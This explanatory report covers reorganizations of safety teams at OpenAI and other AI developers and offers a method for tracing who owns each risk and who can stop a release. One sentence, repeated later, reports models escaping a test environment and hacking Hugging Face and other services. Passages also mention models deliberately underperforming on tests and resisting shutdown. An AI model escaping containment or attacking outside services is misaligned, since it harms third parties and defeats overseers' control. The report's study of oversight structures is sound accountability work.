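The end of the AGI Readiness team is unusually well documented because The Obsolete Newsletter published Brundage's farewell note to colleagues in October 2024. OpenAI transferred the team's work in a fairly orderly way. The Economic Research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and other staff went to various teams. Brundage worked with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment.

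It is harder to trace who took over the advisory work. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not find this controversial. According to the note, the economists got a new manager, but it includes nothing about who would keep telling the board how large the gaps in readiness were. Brundage wanted more independence and said that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", though he thought some limits were reasonable and praised the company's growing investment in safety culture. His complaint resembles the dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper at Google, although Brundage left by choice and OpenAI offered to support his later work.

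### What Mission Alignment did

On September 25, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced Achiam's appointment as head of Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the company created the team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. On an event page, OpenAI (2025) similarly said that Achiam supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission".

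Other reports treat the team as a group of alignment researchers. Gizmodo, for example, calls it the apparent successor to Superalignment. This may be a mistake, but it is an easy one to make because the two teams had similar names, Achiam had been a safety researcher at OpenAI since 2017, and his team appeared four months after Superalignment closed.

OpenAI's own description is the better evidence, and it suggests that the team worked on the company's purpose and how people understood it. The team may also have done some research, especially since it took over projects from AGI Readiness. A list of the seven members' papers and model tests would show whether it did. If there were none, closing the team did not reduce alignment research. If several of the seven were running experiments, OpenAI should be able to say which managers are now responsible for them.

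Platformer reported in early 2026 that OpenAI had broken up the team in the preceding weeks and moved all seven members elsewhere. Achiam became chief futurist. In OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI, with help from the physicist Jason Pruet. Early subjects included international security and the effects of giving models more time to think. He did not mention what happened to his former team. Achiam resigned in early July 2026, about five months into the new role.

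### Preparedness before the dispute

Preparedness is the OpenAI unit that best fits the definition of a frontier safety team. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, which is why some accounts, including one by Obsolete (the same newsletter under its shorter name), date the team from December. The first framework covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

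The team's leadership changed often. Mądry, a professor at MIT, ran it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him, without a public announcement, to research on AI reasoning. Candela replaced him, and Tejal Patwardhan managed daily operations. Candela stepped down in about March 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team to return to hands-on programming. The public learned of it weeks later from his LinkedIn page.

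An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with some concentrating on capabilities and others on evaluations or safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over governance, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed. Its chair was to change every year. OpenAI had therefore spread the Preparedness team's work around the company more than a year before anyone reported that it had disbanded the team.

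In February 2026, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of Preparedness. The team had three announced heads between October 2023 and July 2026, and had none for roughly ten of those 33 months. Turnover was similar above the team. Of the five senior staff who joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, only two, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki, were still in the same or similar jobs by April 2025.

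Frequent changes of leader make it harder to know who is responsible, though they don't prove that the testing got worse. One former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalized that staff could not tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. Duties can also disappear without any change to the team, so counting teams or staff would not reveal the loss. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly pleased that OpenAI had updated its framework in April 2025, but he pointed out that the new version dropped an earlier promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for dangerous subjects such as bioengineering.

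### Summer 2026

On July 10, 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was putting its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Jain would run Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a replacement. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

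Chen told Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. His memo, quoted in the newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, also cited faster model training, much shorter release cycles and growing demands on safety staff as reasons.

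The article objects that Glaese reports to Chen, so the person in charge of safety answers to the person in charge of building models. That is a conflict of interest, but Glaese was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo. The new structure gave an alignment specialist authority over both safety and some research, which could help safety staff get access to models earlier. But a disagreement between safety and research could also end with her and never reach anyone more senior.

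That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Heidecke was due to leave at the end of July. Agarwal, the former chair of the Safety Advisory Group, left that month.

In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Her job was in responsible AI, and her exit got much less attention than those of the frontier safety leaders. Her departure leaves open who now does the work she was hired to do.

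These exits came during a wider turnover of executives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the revenue chief and a former chief operating officer among those who left, and quotes an unnamed source who saw the changes as an overdue removal of weak leaders. A departure from a safety post that summer therefore does not by itself show a protest about safety, though the work still loses its leader. Axios also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization.

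### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarize the report. On August 18, OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

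The two accounts agree more than the headlines suggest. Both say different senior people now lead the work on biological risk and on cybersecurity. The newspaper said those people belonged to existing teams, and TNW, which had heard from OpenAI, treats that as undisputed. Neither account says OpenAI stopped testing for these risks or laid off the staff who did the testing. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself, one of the three areas OpenAI listed.

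The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. The newspaper's account fits the usual meaning of "disbanded" if the specialists no longer share a manager whose main job is catastrophic risk. OpenAI's denial makes sense if a team means people with a common purpose who report to the same executive. Scandinaro could previously compare a worrying biology result with a worrying cyber result and move testers from one area to the other. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, the lowest-level manager with authority over both areas is Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

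TNW and OpenAI's statement also disagree about where the specialists sit in the organization. TNW suggests that senior people inside the teams that ship the product now make the decisions about a critical risk. OpenAI's statement implies that the leads work under the head of safety. The phrase "existing teams" could mean either. An organization chart naming the three leads would clarify this, as would knowing who sets their pay and promotions.

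As of mid-August 2026, the published reporting line ran from the three leads to Jain, from Jain to Glaese, and from Glaese to Chen. In its statement, OpenAI called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim" that the July announcement had used, but did not say whether it had finished its search for a permanent head.

### Five questions about Preparedness

The questions used for the ethics teams give a clearer picture than the argument over the word "disbanded".

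TNW reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's size in July is not public, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it later shrinks. Four resignations by the end of the year, for example, could be a minor loss or half the specialists.

Scandinaro's new assignment and the general destination of the biological and cyber work are known, but no public list shows where the other staff went. A company could provide this information without naming junior employees by giving the number who moved to each group and the share of their time they still spend on dangerous-capability testing. The share of time matters because ten people who each spend a fifth of their time on testing do the work of two full-time testers.

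OpenAI says three duties have leaders. These duties match the three main categories in the April 2025 framework: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework also listed risks that OpenAI was still studying, such as nuclear and radiological weapons and models that deliberately perform badly on tests. The August statement named no leader for those risks and did not say who looks for combinations of risks. For example, a model's hacking skill could help someone break into a laboratory, and its biology knowledge could help them use what they found. Separate cyber and biology teams could each rate their own part of that risk correctly and still miss the combination.

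OpenAI was clearly still using the framework for reviews after July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating that August. This is strong evidence that OpenAI had not abandoned capability testing, but weaker evidence that the new arrangement works, because the announcement came less than three weeks after the reported breakup and much of the testing could have happened under the old arrangement. A model whose testing began in September or later would provide better evidence. An auditor could compare how long its tests took and how many people ran them with the figures for a model from the spring.

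Jain, the new manager, reports to an executive responsible for both research and safety, who reports to the head of research. Unless Jain has a separate way to reach the board, a warning about a model has to pass through people with a stake in finishing that model. Heidecke's departure and Scandinaro's reassignment also removed two people who knew how the previous system worked.

The public evidence supports calling this a transfer, though there is some doubt about how much of the team's shared work survived. Google's 2026 transfer of its responsibility team is the obvious comparison at another developer. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) covers several departures, including that of Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who resigned in February 2026 with a two-page public letter of warning. A resignation like his differs from the closure of a unit, although such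 a letter may tell outsiders a good deal about how a company works.

### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He led the reports for twelve launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A week later, he repeated in an NPR interview that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

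He criticizes how OpenAI works more than who reports to whom. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its protections. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as models become more capable. He wants laboratories to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He also argues that new rules will not be enough without a better science of controlling autonomous AI.

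OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That may well be true, and in the weeks before Robinson's essay the company cancelled a model because of problems found in testing. But the reply does not address his main point, because a company can add safeguards after every failure and still depend on failures to learn where safeguards are needed.

Some independent evidence supports his complaint about speed. Fortune (2024) reported in October 2024 that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, though an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not very fair. Chen himself wrote in a July 2026 memo that release cycles had become much shorter. None of this shows how much time the tests needed, and better tools can make testing faster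 without making it worse. It would be useful to know how many days passed between the testers' first access to the final version of a model and its release, and which tests they ran out of time to finish.

Robinson's departure also means someone else has to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. Outsiders rely on these reports to learn what OpenAI tested and found, so the new lead needs access to results from all three of Jain's research leads and the authority to publish unwelcome ones.

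## Finding the team that owns each listed risk

OpenAI's August 2026 statement gave leaders for three kinds of risk and for none of the others in its framework. The same comparison works on any developer. Start with the company's newest risk list, and for each risk on it look for four things:

1. A named owner
2. A test
3. A published result
4. A rule for what follows a bad result

Note the source and date of each entry and mark whatever is missing. Each mark becomes a question to put to the company.

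The owner is the hardest entry to get right. An owner has to both measure a risk and reduce it. A committee that approves releases doesn't qualify, however senior its members, because it judges results that others produced. A research team that studies a risk comes closer, but only if its managers expect it to act on its findings.

Finding the newest list also takes care. METR's catalogue of twelve policies gives version 2.2 of Anthropic's and version 3.0 of Google's, but both companies have since published newer versions. Google published version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, it was the only version to appear without a press release, so anyone relying on the news could have missed it. Anthropic's dated history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) is a better place to look than a catalogue, but a copy from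 late May ends at version 3.3, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8.

A reader who uses an old version of a policy may put the wrong rule in the fourth entry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether its assessment is adequate and what should happen to the models, which is a weaker commitment than a fixed consequence.

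### How far to trust each document

A frontier safety framework is the best source for the risk list and the rule, but usually a poor source for the owner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and zero on whether the company had an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that point, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

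Those scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A company might have an excellent risk officer who does not appear in its framework, or it might describe the post well but ignore the person who holds it.

Tests and results appear in the model report, often called a model card or system card. A specific score with a described method deserves more trust than a general assurance, because outsiders can often run a similar test on the released model. Developers don't always publish a report, however. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) found that Google had released that model without one, even though the company had agreed that its reports should cover dangerous capabilities as well as "societal risks such as fairness and bias".

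Finding a result can also require reading several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for its evaluation approach, known limitations and acceptable uses. It helps to follow such references to an actual number and record which model Google tested to get it. The frontier results may be in a separate file. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, named after the Frontier Safety Framework, covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and automated AI research, along with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Someone who read only the model card could wrongly mark several of those results as missing.

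A responsible-AI report is a good source for the names of teams and committees. Its totals are usually accurate, but the company chooses what to count, and a count of reviews doesn't show what the reviewers changed. The names also go out of date. Richardson and King signed as heads of responsibility work on the February 2026 blog post announcing Google's report. Months later, Google announced that it was moving a responsibility team out of DeepMind, so their signatures are weak evidence of who runs that work in December.

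Job advertisements often describe duties more exactly than anything else a company publishes, and some name the manager. But they show what the company planned, and an advertisement for a head of biological safety also shows that the post was empty or about to be. When it launched a research institute in March 2026, for instance, Anthropic said it was hiring a small group of analysts and working on new efforts in forecasting and law. Those are reasonable leads, but they shouldn't be listed as existing teams until someone on staff confirms them.

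Statements by staff are the best check on the other documents, because an employee can describe what happens when a test goes badly. A named person who did the work is more reliable than an anonymous colleague from another department. Either may be describing an arrangement that ended when they left, so the date they left matters as much as the date of the interview.

### Microsoft's risks one by one

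Microsoft is a good example because it publishes detailed documents on both kinds of harm. Its newest list of frontier capabilities, from February 2026, has the five described earlier. Microsoft says it keeps a central catalogue of dozens of other risks, in categories that include security, privacy and psychosocial harm. An auditor should ask for that catalogue first.

For biological and cyber capability, the test is Microsoft's graded assessment, and the rule is its promise to pause if engineers cannot bring a rating down to medium. Over the past year, Microsoft also worked with eight outside firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, so the result entry should cite the model's own documentation and stay blank until someone finds the classification there.

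The owner is harder to identify because the framework does not name the team that sends the executive officers their recommendation. The closest passage assigns the choice of outside evaluators to "internal experts who are independent from the model development team". Their independence is worth recording, but the phrase could describe several groups. One candidate is the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's new and high-impact systems to find weaknesses and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. A fair entry would be "testers unnamed, possibly the AI Red Team", with a note that this is a guess.

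Microsoft has settled less about loss of control. It added this risk to the list in February 2026 and has not yet chosen a test for it, so there can be no proper result yet. Its promise to pause over any risk it can't mitigate applies here too, but Microsoft must first decide how much risk is too much, and it is still working on that. Its thresholds for advanced autonomy partly fill the gap. A model rates high if, for example, it can do several days' worth of general work by itself and recover from complex errors. Such a model would get a further review even if nobody had yet tested whether it would resist being shut down.

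The responsible-AI report covers some of what the frontier framework leaves out about bias. Microsoft has added benchmarks on the fair representation of people to its internal testing platform. Its Office of Responsible AI also runs the Sensitive Uses program, so the Office owns the risk of bias in high-stakes uses. The program would cover the hiring software in the earlier example because a rejected applicant loses an opportunity. For an ordinary writing assistant, the product team does its own assessment under the company rulebook, with help from "champions", colleagues in product groups who support the rules day to day.

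The rule for a bad bias result is less clear. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses criteria determine which products get a review. The hiring software would get one, but the criteria set no threshold for deciding whether its 12-point gap between women and men should stop the launch.

Several teams at Microsoft own misuse. Before release, the AI Red Team looks for ways to abuse a system. The Microsoft Security Response Center takes reports of problems, and the company processed more than 11,000 of them in 2025. That year Microsoft also wrote response plans for 13 kinds of incident, and its Digital Crimes Unit helped police dismantle a fraud network that had used AI to target older people. It is sensible for each group to cover a different stage, but that raises the question of who can insist on changing the model when all three keep seeing the same abuse.

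The central catalogue lists privacy, but finding its owner takes a further search. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, would be a good person to ask about all these gaps because she also reviews changes to the frontier framework, though that role does not make her the owner of the biology tests. The Responsible AI Council does not own them either. Its members are corporate vice presidents from across the business, and it holds oversight meetings quarterly.

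### Five developers compared

The same steps give these results for late 2026. Entries marked "Open" still need a document or an answer from the company.

| Developer | Bias | Privacy | Misuse | Biological and cyber capability | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI for high-stakes uses; product teams for others | Open | AI Red Team, Security Response Center and Digital Crimes Unit | Testers unnamed; executive officers decide on release | Open; test in development |
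| Google and Google DeepMind | Open | Open | Trust and safety; Content Adversarial Red Team | Responsibility team of about 90 for biology; cyber open | Open |
| Meta | Open since the 2023 split | Risk organization, as of 2025 | Open | Open | Open |
| Anthropic | Open | Open | Open; Usage Policy sets the rules | Responsible Scaling Officer for biology; Frontier Red Team studies cyber | Responsible Scaling Officer |
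| OpenAI | Open since the head of ethics left | Open | Safety Systems | Separate research leads under Saachi Jain | Research lead for AI self-improvement; alignment under Mia Glaese |

The most common error is to read a listed risk as an owned one, and Google's row is an example. Google's framework sets at least one threshold for each of four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research together with misalignment. But all Google writes about who does the work is that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". frontierrisk rightly calls this governance section thin, because it identifies no team, post or committee. The cyberattack threshold is good evidence that Google takes that risk seriously enough to write it down, but showing that a cyber team owns it requires separate evidence.

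The opposite error is to assume that a risk has no owner because the framework doesn't name one. Google's framework allows the release of a model that has crossed a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. Two months earlier, Google had reported that the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, so the framework probably means that forum. A separate AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on long-term risks. Neither body runs the tests, but press accounts of the summer reorganization described a team of roughly 90 people whose work included testing models for biological, chemical and nuclear risks. At least part of that work therefore had an owner all along, though the governance section of Google's framework didn't mention it.

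An empty entry in the privacy column is weaker evidence that nobody owns the risk than an empty entry in any other column. European data protection law requires many companies that monitor people on a large scale to appoint a data protection officer, so privacy usually has an owner, who is easier to find through the company's privacy notice than through its AI documents. The question to ask that officer is whether anyone tests the models themselves, for example by trying to make them repeat personal details from their training data.

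Anthropic has the most clearly defined single role, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its first scaling policy, in September 2023, promised the role, and the current one makes the officer responsible for carrying out the policy, approving relevant development and release decisions, and ensuring the work has enough resources. The policy covers only catastrophic risks. For other concerns, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The report on Claude Sonnet 5 includes a bias result, but bias still has no named owner. The Societal Impacts team is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic describes its job as studying how people use AI in the real world, which is different from testing a model for bias before release.

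Anthropic's societal researchers belong to the Anthropic Institute, along with the Frontier Red Team and an economics group. SiliconANGLE (2026) dates the Institute's launch to March 11, 2026, under the cofounder Jack Clark. All three teams already existed and got a new manager at the launch. The Institute had about 30 people at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, so the red team and the societal researchers are both small groups.

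Meta's row is the least certain. In May 2025 its chief product officer, Chris Cox, split the generative AI group into an AI products team and an AGI Foundations unit that would build the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* names the leaders of both but mentions no safety or responsibility team. The specialists who had joined the group from Responsible AI in 2023 may have gone to either half or already left, and Meta reorganized again later that year when it formed Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which METR includes in its catalogue, is the first document to check for biological and cyber risks. For bias, the best question is who took over the checks on housing ads after June 2026, when the court's oversight was due to end.

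OpenAI's entries follow from its summer reorganization. They are fairly specific about dangerous capabilities, although the company's August statement described the research leads by subject without naming them.

### Risks that fit neither side

Several of the harms that worry the public most have no obvious place in this table. If a teenager becomes dependent on a chatbot, for example, three teams could each reasonably expect another to take the lead. The harm comes from a product already in use, which makes it a responsible-AI matter. The cause may be the model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which alignment researchers study. The quickest remedy may be an age check, which is usually a job for trust and safety.

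Over the past year, Microsoft added a Sensitive Interactions Policy to its Responsible AI Standard. The policy covers systems that hold open-ended conversations, remember users and adapt to them. Developers of these systems must use techniques that stop them from behaving like a person and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft's own data show the need for such a policy, since nearly one in five health conversations with its Copilot assistant involved someone assessing their own symptoms. Because the policy is part of the Standard, the risk of emotional entanglement falls on the responsible-AI side. At Google, by contrast, the team that studied chatbots' psychological effects also tested for weapons risks.

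The published record shows that the teams developing Microsoft's image generators, rather than an ethics or frontier safety team, were the first to own the risk of sexual deepfakes. Microsoft launched MAI-Image-1 in fall 2025 and its successor in spring 2026. The development teams identified explicit violence, nudity and threats to child safety as the main risks. Microsoft then added safeguards to the models, to the platform through which customers use them, and to its own Bing Image Creator. Under the company's process, product and assessment teams check that developers have found, measured and reduced the risks.

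This lets developers fix a problem in the model and not just filter its output. The weak point is the list of risks. A sexual deepfake does harm because it shows a real person who never agreed to it, and checking a picture for nudity doesn't detect that. A nudity filter could let through a suggestive picture of a clothed colleague. Microsoft is also extending watermarks and records of origin across its products, but these mainly help people recognize a fake that already exists. It would be worth asking the developers who tests whether the generator will produce a recognizable private person, and what score would delay a release.

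Manipulation has no single owner because it can happen at different scales. Frontier safety teams look for a model that could shift beliefs across a population. Google has an exploratory threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Microsoft lists manipulation but has no threshold yet, and relies partly on terms of use that forbid customers from manipulating people. OpenAI included persuasion in its first framework, but not among the three main categories in the 2025 version. A chatbot that talks one lonely customer into spending their savings is also manipulative, but not at the scale frontier safety teams look for. The team that handles vulnerable users would most likely own that risk.

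Cyber misuse can be missing from one list and present on another. Anthropic's scaling policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for hacking. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to meet a California law, does cover cyber offense, and its Frontier Red Team works on the subject, so anyone using the scaling policy alone would miss both. According to SiliconANGLE, the team used Claude to search Firefox's code for security flaws and later tested whether the model could develop exploits for them on its own.

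Those experiments measure what the model can do. Catching a customer who is using it to break into a hospital's computers is a separate job, which involves watching accounts, enforcing the Usage Policy and deciding when to call the police. The two jobs need different skills and produce different evidence, so a careful reviewer lists cyber capability and cyber misuse separately and looks for an owner for each.

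## Tracing reporting lines and the power to stop a release

What happens after a bad test result depends largely on whom the risk owner reports it to. A reader can trace the reporting line by listing the head of the team, that person's manager, and so on up to the chief executive or the board, then finding the first manager who is also responsible for shipping the product. Below that manager, testers and developers who disagree have different bosses. That manager weighs the test result against the launch date, and can settle the disagreement without anyone higher up hearing about it.

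Every reporting line eventually reaches someone who oversees both testing and releases, if only the chief executive, so the useful detail to record is how many levels up that person is. Suppose a biology tester wants two more weeks and the model is due out on Thursday. If the tester's own manager also runs the launch, that manager can refuse the request after a short conversation. If only the chief executive oversees both, the heads of testing and product must each make their case, probably in writing, before anyone decides.

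At OpenAI, the mark belongs at Mia Glaese, one step above the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that her post covers both research and safety. A strict reader might put the mark higher, since Glaese runs research and not sales. But delaying a model also holds up the research side of her own organization, which is the kind of conflict the mark is meant to show.

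An organization chart leaves out some of what matters, so it helps to ask who sets the team head's pay, who approves the team's budget, who can remove the head, and how staff can raise concerns outside the reporting line. In the version of its scaling policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and a way to reach board members if the complaint was about that officer. Such a route helps only if staff use it, so an auditor should ask how many reports came through it last year.

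### Four places a team can sit

| Place | Access to information | Independence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, compliance or policy | Often late and through documents | High from developers, lower from the company's legal and political interests | Reviewers check the paperwork and miss a harm that no rule covers |
| Product | Early on launch plans and users, patchier on how the model works | Low | The team recommends only what fits the schedule |
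| Research | Earliest on unreleased models | Low where the same managers want the model finished | A worrying result becomes a topic for more research |
| Directly under the chief executive or board | Depends on what other groups pass on | High from everyone but the chief executive | Good advice arrives after the design is settled |

These are tendencies, and a determined manager can overcome any of them. Google's responsibility team moved to the arrangement in the first row in 2026, and Meta's responsible-AI specialists moved to the one in the second row in 2023.

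The case for putting safety teams under research is strongest for alignment work, which needs large models to experiment on. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that after the Superalignment leaders quit in 2024, OpenAI said it had moved their researchers into its wider research arm instead of keeping them isolated. The argument is weaker for release testing because, although testers also need early access to models, they may produce results that the head of research would prefer not to have.

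A risk team near the top of a company can have less power than its position suggests. TNW points out that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings that nobody acts on. The team may also have to ask a research director for access to the model it is supposed to judge.

### Who can say no

A team's power to stop a release has to be checked separately from its reporting line, because a team two steps from the chief executive may only give advice. The quickest test is to ask what happens if the team says nothing. A release that needs the team's signature can't go ahead without it, but if the team only has a right to comment, the release proceeds, and a tester who has run out of time can't hold it back.

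The next questions are who can override a refusal, whether they have to give written reasons, and who gets a copy. The range of activities the authority covers also matters. A model that is good at hacking can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, so authority over releases alone comes too late for some risks.

OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure of the five companies compared here. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version dating from April 2025, a release goes through six steps:

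1. Staff run automated tests on the model and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee, judges whether the model has crossed a High or Critical threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first, such as a laboratory trial or an attack by human experts.
3. If the model is over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.
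4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger protections or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no authority to stop a release. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a decision by staying silent. The April 2025 framework did not name the members, as Obsolete noted at the time, so outsiders could not tell how many had a stake in the launch.

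The board can stop a release. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. Sam Altman was an original member of the committee, but in September 2024 OpenAI announced that he was no longer on it and that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would be its chair. Altman's absence made the committee a better check on his decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the company's restructuring, describes agreements with two state attorneys general that require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security.

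The committee may learn of a problem too late to stop a release. OpenAI promises it "visibility into processes" and any report it asks for, but that doesn't commit the company to sending the committee every Capabilities Report a week before launch. Directors who first hear of a problem on release day can still order the company to withdraw the model, but outsiders may have used it for days by the time they do, and the company can't recall weights it has already published.

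### The other four companies

The table compares OpenAI with the other developers. "Open" again marks an entry that still needs a document or an answer from the company. The entries for Meta and for what Anthropic's board sees come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed in 2025.

| Developer | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the board sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
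| OpenAI | Testing staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board | Reports it asks for |
| Anthropic | Testing staff, with some internal and outside comment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Open | Capability and safeguards reports |
| Google DeepMind | Open | "The appropriate governance function", probably the Launch Review forum | Open | Open |
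| Microsoft | Testers the company does not name | Executive officers or their delegates | Open | Open |
| Meta | Specialists and managers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Open | Open |

Anthropic is the only one of the five to give a dedicated risk officer a share in the decision, not just an advisory role. Stelling and colleagues raise a problem with this, because risk managers usually separate the people who make a decision from those who challenge it, and the officer's duties seem to include both. Someone who has approved a release is badly placed to question it later. The policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed also involved the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Before Anthropic released a model, the trust was to receive the decision, the safeguards report and any feedback on the report. The policy was rewritten in February, so anyone relying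 on the trust would need to check that it still includes this step.

At Google DeepMind, the Launch Review forum appears to have the power to stop a release, because a model over a threshold could not be released without the forum's approval. Without a list of the forum's members, outsiders cannot tell whether the people accepting the risk are the people who built the model. The AGI Futures Council has no published role in approving particular launches.

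Microsoft scored the highest of the twelve companies for designating risk owners, the people accountable for risks. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% because it delegates the decision to named ranks of senior executive. It scored 10% or less on escalation, the steps for passing an urgent problem upward. A tester at Microsoft can therefore find out who makes the final decision more easily than what to do if that person ignores their recommendation.

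Meta commits to stopping development when its protections fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. Suppose Meta's testers find that a new model could help a novice make a nerve agent, and a rival's model already on sale could do the same. Meta's model would not uniquely enable the catastrophe, so the leadership team could release it without breaking the commitment. OpenAI has a related clause that lets it relax its protections if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the competitor.

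### Release reviews for bias and other product harms

None of these procedures deals with bias. OpenAI says it continues to study persuasion and the prevention of bias in its products outside the framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet California and European law, covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not bias. This brings manipulation back within a formal framework, although OpenAI expects to handle most of that risk by monitoring use after release.

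Suppose OpenAI tests a model before launch and finds that it raises novices' success on a weapons-related task by 35 percentage points and wrongly rejects qualified women 12 points more often than qualified men. The weapons result goes into a report, then to a committee, then to the chief executive, and the board can ask to see it. OpenAI has published no route for the bias result to reach any of them, though it may well have an internal one. To check, an auditor should ask to see the last bias result that delayed a launch.

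Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program is the most developed review on the responsible-AI side. It has a clear trigger and thousands of hours of experience, but its reviewers only advise, and Microsoft has not published a bias score that would require it to delay a launch. The product lead presumably makes the final decision in ordinary cases. In serious cases, it is unclear whether the Office of Responsible AI can refuse a release or can only take its objection to a more senior executive.

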